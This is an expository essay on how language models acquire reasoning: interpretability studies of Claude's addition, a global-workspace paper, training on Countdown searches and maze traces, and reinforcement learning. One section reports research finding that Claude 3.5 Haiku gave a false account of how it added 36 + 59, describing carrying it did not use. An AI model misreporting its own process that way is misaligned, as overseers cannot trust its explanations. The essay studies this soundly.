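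More games do not help in the same way to show how a player chose her move. She may have calculated six moves ahead, or put her rook on e1 because it looked right. The record differs only where these two methods lead to different moves, errors or thinking times. Where they don't, the network's design and training determine which method it learns, as they did with the orbits.

A designer who wanted a network to play chess the way people do could restrict it in the ways that people are restricted, for example by letting it follow only a few lines of play at a time. The designer would first need to know a good deal about how people play. Alternatively, the designer could train the network on a richer record, such as a grandmaster's notes on the lines she considered and rejected, although she may have worked out some of those after the game.

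## Addition: the same sums by a different procedure

A grandmaster's notes show how she thinks only if she is right about how she chose her moves. This is harder to check in a person than in a language model, because researchers can ask the model how it reached an answer and then trace what happened inside it. Researchers at Anthropic did this with the sum 36 + 59, and the model's explanation was false.

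### How people add 36 and 59

At school, children learn to add from the right. For 36 + 59, they add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5, carry 1, and add 3 + 5 + 1 to get nine tens. This works for numbers of any length and requires only a memorized table of one-digit sums. It is awkward without paper because it gives the last digit first, and people say numbers starting with the first digit.

Adults who add in their heads often describe other methods. To add 36 and 59, one person rounds 59 up to 60, gets 96 and takes away 1. Another adds 30 and 50, then 6 and 9, and combines the 80 and 15. The record contains all these methods, in textbooks and in advice on mental arithmetic, but it contains far more sums without any working, such as the totals on invoices.

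### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds them

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found that it works on the sum along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives something near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up that the sum ends in 5.

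The model then combines the two results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate can be off by as much as four and still give the right answer. The model doesn't need to carry, because its estimate is based on both full numbers and so already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

Like many people, the model has memorized the one-digit sums. Someone might also check a restaurant bill by estimating the total and looking at the last digit, but somebody would already have added up the bill in another way.

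### Tracing the sum and interfering with it

A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so watching individual units explains little. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features", of which only about 235 are active at each token. Because so few are active at once, a researcher can often work out what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it.

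The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a square grid, with one number along each side. A feature that responds to sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to particular last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Removing the weak contributions left a diagram of the steps from the question to 95. The diagram included a third path, which estimates the size of the answer more precisely than the rough path does.

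The diagram describes the substitute, and the real model might work differently, so the researchers reversed the activity of chosen features in the real model. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The estimate of the size was still intact, but the last digit was now that of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the rough size of the two numbers, the path for the last digit still worked as before. These results fit the diagram well, but others fit less well. Suppressing "ends in 9" should likewise have produced 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91.

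The network's design helps to explain why it looks up the last digits. A unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one unit had to detect in a single step that two digits add up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four digits, so the unit's totals for these two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for the first two. If both totals in the first pair are high enough, at least one in the second pair must be too, and the unit will also respond to a sum that doesn't equal 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which features for particular combinations, such as 6 and 9, provide.

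These features are also active where readers wouldn't expect addition. Lindsey and colleagues found the one for 6 and 9 active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and the model correctly continued with 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. Scholars who cite a journal don't describe any addition, and most don't do any, but their citations still contain sums that a network can learn from.

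There is no single figure for how much of the model the method leaves unexplained. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In Haiku, the features reproduced the activity they were meant to replace with an error of about 22 per cent. This error is in internal activity, so it does not mean that the method explains 78 per cent of what the model does. In a smaller model, the substitute running on its own predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest ones. Ameisen and colleagues also left out how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw on. The interventions make the account of addition better supported than these figures suggest, but it is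 surely incomplete.

### Adding on a circle

Other researchers started from a different point and reached a similar account. On a clock face with ten evenly spaced marks, from 0 to 9, the marks are 36 degrees apart, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, so the hand ends up at 5, the last digit of 15. The same clock gives the last digit of 36 + 59, because each extra ten adds a full turn.

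A network doesn't have to store the angles. It can store the horizontal and vertical position of each mark, which are the cosine and sine of its angle, and combine them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For 6 and 9 this is (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1. The matching formula for the sine gives 0, so the result is the point (−1, 0), which lies halfway round the clock, at the 5.

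This clock can't distinguish 95 from 85. A clock with a hundred marks can, but its marks are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise would turn 95 into 94 or 96. A network that uses both can take the rough size from the hundred-mark clock and the last digit from the other, much as Haiku does.

Neel Nanda, who also studied the Othello network, and four co-authors found a method of this kind in 2023. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they trained a small network on addition in which the count returns to zero at 113, so that 100 + 50 is 37. They gave the network only these sums and their answers, with no text about arithmetic. It learned to represent the numbers as points on several circles and to add them by rotation.

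Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same thing in models trained on text. They describe each number by its place on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks and its position along a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix. At some layers, this description, which has nine adjustable quantities, fitted the models' activity just before the answer better than a standard statistical summary with 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models they examined add by combining the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum.

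Ameisen and colleagues think their own features amount to rough and precise versions of this method. But some important features respond to numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which don't fit a scheme of circles. They also cite Nikankin and colleagues, who described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", the same phrase that critics used about the Othello network. So the models probably follow a less tidy procedure than the formula.

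On either description, the procedure does not come from anything people wrote about addition. Textbooks don't teach children to add by rotating points on a circle, and Nanda's network learned the method from sums alone. The record supplied the models with questions and correct answers, and training produced a way to get from one to the other that suited the network.

### The explanation the model gave

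Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it got 95. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the sum in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to carrying.

Their explanation is that the model learned the two abilities separately. It learned to explain sums by predicting people's written explanations, which mostly describe carrying. It learned to add because training kept whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate, whether or not the resulting method matched the explanation.

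The reply misreports how the model added, but it describes a correct way to add. A model that writes out a long sum in a chain of thought may actually carry. Text about a procedure can therefore teach a model to follow it in writing, even if the model uses a different one when it answers immediately.

### People are often wrong about themselves too

Human explanations of this kind can be just as unreliable. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position when asked for reasons. Nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked about it directly.

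The last pair may really have felt softer to a woman who chose it, in which case her report is accurate but leaves out why it felt softer. Nisbett and Wilson, however, argued more generally that people often have no access to the causes of their choices, so they work out a plausible reason for them. In several other experiments, outsiders who had only heard the situation described gave much the same reasons as the people who had been in it.

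If that is right, a shopper's explanation mostly reflects what her society considers a good reason for preferring one pair of stockings to another. A language model can learn these reasons from reviews and conversations. Its account of carrying has a similar origin, because people usually describe carrying when asked how they added two numbers.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to such findings in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and later in the book *Protocol Analysis*. They argued that the accuracy of a report depends on when researchers ask for it and what they ask. Someone working out 36 + 59 by adding tens and units has to keep 80 in mind while she adds 6 and 9. If she thinks aloud as she adds, she only has to voice what is already in her memory, and her report is usually reliable. But if a researcher asks someone afterwards why she liked some stockings, the answer may never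 have been in her memory, and she has to infer it.

The same argument explains why thinking aloud also leaves things out. She can report that 6 and 9 made 15, but not how 15 came to mind, because such a well-practised step has no intermediate results. Haiku had to explain itself in these same unfavourable conditions, since it was asked only after it had answered, and it had produced the answer without writing down any steps.

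The record contains false accounts of thinking as well as true ones, and people seldom mark which is which. Transcripts of people thinking aloud are rare. Most explanations come from people who already had the answer and wanted to justify or teach it. A network that learns to predict explanations has to learn the common errors too.

### A shared workspace inside the model

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) suggests that models may nevertheless organize some of their reasoning much as people do. It draws on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialized processes run in the human mind at the same time without our awareness, while a small amount of information enters a common workspace where all of them can use it. The paper gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts her posture without her noticing, but who can describe and think over her plan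 for where to go shopping.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claim that Anthropic's Claude models contain something that plays a similar role. They searched for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it is about to. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the activity would affect the model's final activity at that point in the text and at all later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts:

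J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

The researchers could use J to calculate, for each token in the vocabulary, the pattern of activity that generally makes the model more likely to write that token. Averaging removes patterns that lead to a token only in one particular context. Typically about 25 of these patterns are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. The researchers call the patterns collectively the J-space.

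One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" became active inside the model, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swapping the patterns produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

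To test whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activity, the researchers located such unspoken concepts by a different method and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it for that of another concept changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also kept the new concept from entering the J-space by another route.

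The theory also predicts that routine tasks do not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers deleted the most active patterns, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but it failed almost all questions that required two steps. It did much better on mathematical problems if it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then on the page.

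Arithmetic in several steps also looks more human than a single sum. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. A person doing this in her head would report the same numbers in the same order. But this match is only weak evidence of a human procedure, because almost any system that works through the expression step by step will reach 21 and then 42.

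The workspace might also explain Haiku's false report. Perhaps a result such as 21 enters the workspace, while the process that produced it from 4 and 17 stays outside, where the model cannot report on it. This would fit the finding that swapping one number word's pattern for another's often failed to change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, but also that their method may represent small numbers badly.

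### What the critics accept and doubt

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They also see a similarity between the model's mistaken account of how it adds and people's mistakes about themselves, though they say this needs more study.

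Their main reservation is that loops of activity keep information in the brain's workspace, whereas a language model passes its activity through the layers only once for each token. They grant that many layers and many tokens might serve the same function as these loops. The number of active patterns also puzzled them, because people can hold only three or four things in mind. A later analysis found that many of the patterns overlap and amount to about six ideas.

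Dehaene and Naccache had also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden way something either enters human awareness or does not. Gurnee and colleagues then gave Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names in varying proportions. Activity in the early layers followed the proportions closely, but a little over a third of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, find strong evidence that the model can report and reason with some of its representations and not with others. They are less sure that these representations belong to one connected system. The original researchers selected the patterns for their effect on what the model writes later, so it is not very surprising that the patterns have effects in many places, and each might have them through its own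 mechanism. The method can also find only concepts that have their own token. A vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" but none for "sheepdog".

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not release the model's internal numbers. Nanda's contribution to the commentary replicates some of the findings on an open model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another. Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Hugging Face concludes from the results that Claude has experiences.

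It is less clear that the model got this organization from human writing. Dehaene and Naccache take the results to mean that a workspace already exists after pretraining. Pretraining is therefore the likely source, but the workspace doesn't necessarily come from anything specifically human in the data. They suggest that a workspace may be a good solution for any system that has to chain steps of reasoning and reuse the results. Brains and networks might therefore arrive at it independently, as Leela learned to look ahead in chess without human games. Training a similar network on computer-generated, multi-step problems, with no human text, could test whether a workspace develops there too.

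## Number puzzles: training on answers and training on the search for them

Researchers have already trained networks on computer-generated problems with several steps, mainly to find out whether a model learns more from solutions or from records of the search for them. They most often use a problem from Countdown, a British television game in which contestants add, subtract, multiply and divide given numbers to reach a target. Viewers hear the solution, but not the combinations the contestant tried and abandoned during the previous thirty seconds.

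### One puzzle, with and without the search

In the researchers' version, a player must use every number exactly once. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through the small example of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5.

| Clean solution | Search |
|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10 |
| 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 10 = 13, wrong |
| | 10 − 3 = 7, wrong |
| | Back to the start |
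| | 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6 |
| | 5 + 6 = 11, wrong |
| | 6 − 5 = 1, wrong |
| | Back to the start |
| | 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5 |
| | 5 + 5 = 10, right |

The search starts with a tempting mistake, 2 × 5, which equals 10 but leaves the 3 unused. The clean solution is the end result of this search process.

A larger puzzle shows why clean solutions are hard to learn from. One way to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 is to add 74 and 24 to get 98, add 36 and 44 to get 80, and subtract 80 from 98. A network that has to predict "74 + 24" as the first step must already have worked out that this leads to 18. In a record of a search, most lines are simple calculations with numbers that the text has just listed, so the network can predict them one at a time. One program's search for this puzzle takes 31 calculations and finds a different solution, 30 − 12. It had produced both 30 and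 12 by its sixth calculation, but it tried 24 others before subtracting 12 from 30.

### Learning from wrong turns

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained two identical small networks from scratch on 500,000 four-number puzzles. One learned from a clean solution to every puzzle, and the other from searches by 12 simple programs. Some programs followed one line of calculation to its end before trying another, while others kept several going at once. They also used different rules for judging which numbers looked promising. Only 57 per cent of these searches reached the target, so the second network had far fewer correct answers to learn from.

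It nevertheless solved 51 per cent of new puzzles, compared with 26 per cent for the network trained on clean solutions. Part of this advantage comes from having more chances, because it can try dozens of combinations and needs only one to work, while the other network has to continue from its first sum. But the searching network could use those chances only because its training text included failed attempts and recoveries from them.

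The network did not simply copy one of the programs. Its searches overlapped most with those of a program that followed one line at a time, but that overlap was only 0.57, where 1 would mean that both had tried exactly the same combinations. On average, the programs solved slightly more puzzles than the network, which also had to learn arithmetic and made about two mistakes per search.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the network further on its own attempts. In one method, they trained it on its successful searches and repeated the process three times. In another, they used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the search's success and length. Each method raised accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved networks made fewer arithmetic mistakes and reached solutions sooner. They solved about 36 per cent of the puzzles that the searches in the training data had failed to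 solve, and about 4 per cent of a harder set that none of the 12 programs could solve. A learner that starts from recorded searches can therefore go beyond the procedures that produced them, though here it did so on only a small share of the harder puzzles.

These results support a specific version of the pessimists' complaint about the human record. According to Gandhi and colleagues, most training text gives the outcome of a decision without the process of reaching it. If so, a model trained on it may be missing the part that would help it most. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned to play without any record of a search, but it trained on 15 billion evaluations. The Countdown experiment can't show how much searching people have written down, because programs generated all its searches.

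### Four habits

A later study offers some evidence on that. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning on Countdown to train two pretrained language models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both scored poorly at first, but by the end Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama only about 30 per cent.

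To explain the difference, the researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Suppose the puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Someone working backwards might notice that 32 is 8 × 4, set the subgoal of making 8 from the other three numbers, and find 30 − 25 + 3.

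Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama before the reinforcement learning began. This matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. If a model never backtracks, the training has no backtracking to reward. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it reached the target. So a model may put less of its checking into words as it gets better at a task, much as people do.

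Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so the habits might have had nothing to do with Qwen's success. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed the habits, and trained Llama on 1,000 of them before the reinforcement learning. Llama then did at least as well as Qwen. When the examples displayed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened the other two. Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent when the examples contained no reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, so length alone did not explain the gain.

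Examples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. In such an example, a solver might try 30 + 25, note that 55 is too high, turn back, and eventually settle on 31. The answer is wrong, but the example still shows how to work on a puzzle, and reinforcement learning can reward correct answers later. If this holds more widely, a forum post by someone who never solved her problem could be more useful for learning to reason than a page of correct answers.

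### How often people write the habits down

Gandhi and colleagues next looked for the habits in web text, using a larger Qwen model to classify 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical pages, OpenWebMath and FineMath. Backtracking and checking were rare even there. This fits the idea that people tidy up their reasoning before they publish it, although the model may also have missed some habits expressed in unusual ways.

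The researchers then selected pages from OpenWebMath that contained the habits, and others that showed almost none. The larger Qwen model rewrote each page as a question, some thoughts and an answer. This produced two collections of 8.3 million tokens each, which is tiny compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Llama did about as well as Qwen after training on the collection with the habits, followed by reinforcement learning on Countdown, but improved much less when the other collection was used instead.

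This suggests that the web contains enough recorded process to teach the habits, if somebody selects the right pages, but the rewriting weakens that conclusion. The researchers told the larger Qwen model to include the habits when rewriting the first collection, but not the second. Some of the backtracking that Llama learned may have come from Qwen rather than from the people who wrote the pages. Training on the selected pages in their original wording would be a cleaner test.

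It is also unclear where Qwen got its habits. Outsiders can't inspect its training text, which may have included reasoning by other models as well as by people.

### Reasoning that grew without examples

The Chinese company DeepSeek produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning alone, using no examples of reasoning after pretraining. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024 and since extended, simple rules supplied all the rewards. The model earned rewards for giving the known solution or writing a program that ran correctly, and for putting its reasoning in the required format, whether or not the reasoning made sense.

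The model's reasoning grew longer during this training, and it began to check its work and start again when something looked wrong. DeepSeek's researchers highlighted an "aha moment", in which the model broke off to reconsider its approach. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. For the version it released as DeepSeek-R1, the company collected thousands of examples of thinking in a conversational, human-like style and trained the model on them before further reinforcement learning. The way R1 appears to talk to itself is therefore poor evidence that it thinks like a person, since DeepSeek chose that style partly for readers.

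R1-Zero shows that a model can come to reason at length without examples of reasoning in its *later* training. But pretraining had already exposed the model to an enormous number of worked solutions, proofs and arguments, so the result doesn't show that human reasoning was unnecessary. Reinforcement learning may have created the model's self-correction, or it may have made the model do often what it did only rarely after pretraining.

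### New abilities or better odds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to settle this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on a single attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A in 20 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on A to 90 per cent but lowers the rate on B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the pretrained model 11. With 128 attempts at each, the pretrained model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, so its average is about 96 per cent. The trained model still can't solve B, so its average is only 50 per cent.

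Yue and colleagues found roughly this in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the models they had started from overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematical problems, the larger pretrained model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

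A model that makes many attempts may sometimes guess the right answer, so the researchers also read the reasoning. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the pretrained model had solved in a collection of school mathematics, at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning. The pretrained model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this evidence is thin because it comes from only two competition problems. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had added no fundamentally new reasoning.

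They got a different result from distillation, in which one model learns from text written by a stronger one. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning could solve problems that its pretrained version could not, even with many attempts. In these experiments, training on another model's reasoning added more than practice did.

The models in this study date from early 2025 or before, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning could take a model beyond its starting point. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can if the training follows a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier problems before harder ones. This could plausibly help because a model gets no reward to learn from on a hard problem it never solves, but it may first learn the necessary steps on easier ones.

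Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program picking tokens at random would eventually write any proof, so they limit the number of attempts to about a thousand. Still, a student who finds the right method once in a thousand attempts has barely learned it, and she also has to know which of her thousand answers is right. If she improves to nine times in ten, she has learned something important, even if no method is new to her.

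If Yue and colleagues are right about their models, most of the reasoning those models display after reinforcement learning came from pretraining. That favours the view that a learner can recover reasoning from the human record. But a pretrained model may also combine pieces of text into reasoning that no person has followed, so a solution among its attempts doesn't show that it learned the solution from people.

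### Searches of the wrong maze

The Countdown experiments suggest that a model benefits from being shown a process, but an experiment with mazes casts doubt on whether it then follows that process. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each path, the training text listed the steps of a search by A*, a standard algorithm.

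A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored from, and gives each one a score:

f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h is an estimate of the remaining distance, found by adding the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. A cell that is 5 steps from the start, with 3 columns and 4 rows to go, scores 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. The algorithm always explores the cell with the lowest score next, so it tries promising directions first and returns to others when walls block the way. Because every step follows strict rules, a program can check whether a network's written search is valid, which nobody can do reliably for reasoning in ordinary English.

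A network trained on 500,000 such examples solved 80 per cent of new mazes of the same type, and 98 per cent of its correct paths came with a valid search. The researchers then replaced each maze's search in the training data with one from a different maze and trained another network. This network solved 83 per cent of new mazes, but none of the searches it wrote was valid. It typically began exploring from a cell that was not the start, or went through a wall, and then gave a correct path through the actual maze. A network trained on paths alone solved 10 per cent.

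Networks trained on mazes with loops showed a larger difference. On cave-like mazes, a type missing from the training data, the network trained on the wrong searches solved 95 per cent, against 62 per cent for the one trained on correct searches. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the network trained on correct searches from 56 to 89 per cent on the type of maze it was trained on, but the share of its correct answers that had a valid search fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

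Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the written search may work as a kind of extra prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not the search's steps make sense. The wrong searches still had the right form and contained general information about mazes. Writing them may also give a network time to work out the path internally.

One of their own results suggests that meaning matters more than this. Accuracy fell when they replaced some of the searches with wrong ones, but recovered when they replaced all of them. They take this to mean that the training text needs to be consistent more than it needs to be correct. But if networks never used the content of correct searches, it is hard to see why a few wrong ones would do harm. It seems more likely that a network relies on the searches when they are dependable and otherwise finds another method.

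The results were also different for Qwen3-8B, a larger model already pretrained on text. Valmeekam and colleagues trained it further on written descriptions of the searches and tested it on mazes with long corridors, a type not included in that training. It solved 99 per cent after training on correct searches, 77 per cent after training on wrong ones, and 78 per cent after training on paths alone. On the cave-like mazes, training on paths alone worked best. The wrong searches therefore gave this model no advantage over paths alone, while the correct ones sometimes helped a lot. The researchers say that their findings seem to extend to pretrained models, but this overstates the benefit of training on wrong searches.

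### Does the learner adopt the process?

A valid search followed by a correct path doesn't prove that the network used the search to find the path. In about 8 per cent of responses from the network trained on correct searches, the search followed all the rules of A* but the final path differed from the one the search had found. The network must have produced those final paths at least partly in some other way.

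Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a separate network on 50,000 mazes whose correct searches were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It did badly on mazes that required longer searches. On the longest, it solved only 16 per cent, and about half of its correct paths came with invalid searches. They conclude that it had learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. That may be true, but a longer search also gives more opportunities for error, just as people who know how to do long multiplication make more mistakes when the numbers are longer. A network that made one mistake in every 10,000 tokens would spoil about a third of its 4,000-token searches, even if it had otherwise learned the algorithm perfectly.

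In Countdown, the network trained on searches succeeds when a line of its search reaches the target, so it finds the answer by writing the search. If it wrote a search for some other puzzle, it would fail. It may still choose which numbers to try by some hidden calculation, but it tries them on the page. In the maze experiment, by contrast, the path comes after the search, and a network can compute the path separately.

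This also explains why the maze result doesn't contradict the finding about wrong answers. The examples that helped Llama reached wrong answers, but their steps were about the puzzle being solved. Filler did not help Llama. The swapped searches were for a different maze, and a network trained on them had to find the path another way.

So a learner seems to adopt a process it is shown when the process helps it predict the answer and it has no easier method. The best test of whether it has adopted the process would be to change a step in the written search and see whether the answer changes accordingly, much as Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features inside Haiku.

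### Telling strategies apart

People often solve the same type of problem in different ways, so the record mixes their strategies without labels. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, asked whether one could separate them. They trained language models on solutions to six types of task, including sorting lists, finding paths through grids and adding long numbers. The training solutions for each type used several known methods, but the text never named them. A simple probe of a model's internal activity could often identify which method the model was using.

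To make the strategies explicit, they added a hidden code to the model, hoping that each code would come to stand for a strategy. One part of the new system reads the problem and picks a code, and another writes a solution from both. The usual training method failed because the original model could already predict the solutions well without a code, so the new one learned to ignore it.

Their remedy focuses on the few points in a solution where the strategy mostly shows. Someone adding two long numbers, for example, may start with the units or with the largest digits. The first line shows which, and most of the working after that is predictable. Altabaa and Lafferty gave more weight in training to the tokens that the original model had found hard to predict, so that the code became useful for predicting them. When they gave more weight to the easy tokens instead, the codes matched the strategies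 less well.

They tested the system by taking a code from one problem and using it on another. With the new training, the same code usually led to the same strategy on both problems, and the solutions remained valid. A code's meaning could change between tasks, so one that stood for a method of sorting could stand for an unrelated method of solving equations.

This is encouraging for finding distinct human methods in a mixed record, but the experiment was much easier than the real task would be. The researchers had chosen the strategies themselves and could check each solution automatically, whereas people switch methods halfway through a problem and use some that nobody has described. The technique also requires solutions with the working written out. It might separate Ben, who writes "60 + 42", from Carla, who writes "120 − 18", but it couldn't if both wrote only the answer, 102.

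## Mathematical writing: restoring the reasoning that authors leave out

A published proof shows far more working than a bare answer, but it rarely shows how the mathematician found it. For *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked colleagues what went on in their heads while they worked. Practically all those in America said they avoided thinking in words, or even in precise algebraic symbols, and used vague images.

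Hadamard described the mental images he used to follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof multiplies the known primes together, for example 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310, and adds 1. Dividing 2,311 by any of the five leaves a remainder of 1, so any prime that divides 2,311 must be a new one. As he went through these steps, Hadamard saw a confused mass for the known primes, a remote point for their product, and a second point just beyond it. He saw the new prime as a place somewhere between the mass and the first point. That last image is wrong for these numbers, because 2,311 is itself prime and so the new prime belongs at the second point. Hadamard said he needed the images to hold the parts of the argument together, yet no reader of the written proof would guess that they existed.

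Albert Einstein wrote to Hadamard that words "do not seem to play any role in my mechanism of thought". He worked with images and something like muscular sensations, then had to search laboriously for words. But George Pólya found that the right word could help him fix an idea in his mind. These are also reports from memory, which Ericsson and Simon considered less reliable than thinking aloud, but they fit the evidence from Varley's patients that mathematical ability can survive the loss of grammar.

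In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, described another gap. He thought the people who work on a topic hold most of the mathematical understanding of it, and that papers only support that understanding. One specialist can explain a result to another in minutes with sketches and gestures. In a paper, the specialist translates the same idea into symbols and logic, and a reader may need days to translate it back.

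Thurston had learned this from experience. In the 1970s he proved theorems about structures called foliations so quickly, and wrote them up so tersely, that other mathematicians left the field. They wanted a way of thinking about foliations more than they wanted his answers.

Some of this thinking does reach the record. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited mathematicians to solve a problem together in the comments on his blog, and those comments still include their failed ideas. But such records are rare, so some researchers have used models to write the missing reasoning.

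### Treating a text as the outcome of hidden thoughts

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) starts from how people read research papers. A careful reader checks each claim against what she knows and tries to work out how the author got from one line to the next. She learns a lot from a few pages, whereas a language model needs a large part of the web. Computing power is also growing much faster than the supply of human writing, so developers have a practical reason to get more out of each page.

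Ruan and colleagues call the text X and the thoughts behind it Z, and assume that

p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z)

The probability that someone has certain thoughts (Z) and writes a certain text (X) is the probability of the thoughts multiplied by the probability of the text given those thoughts. The web contains the text X but hardly ever the thoughts Z.

They therefore train one model both to infer the thoughts from a text, which they write as q(Z | X), and to produce the thoughts first and then the text. Both tasks are ordinary next-token prediction. For each passage, a simulated coin toss decides whether the thoughts go before or after the text, and an added marker indicates the task.

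To get the first set of thoughts, Ruan and colleagues cut web pages into passages of about eight sentences and gave each passage, along with the text before it, to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They prompted it for the background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim.

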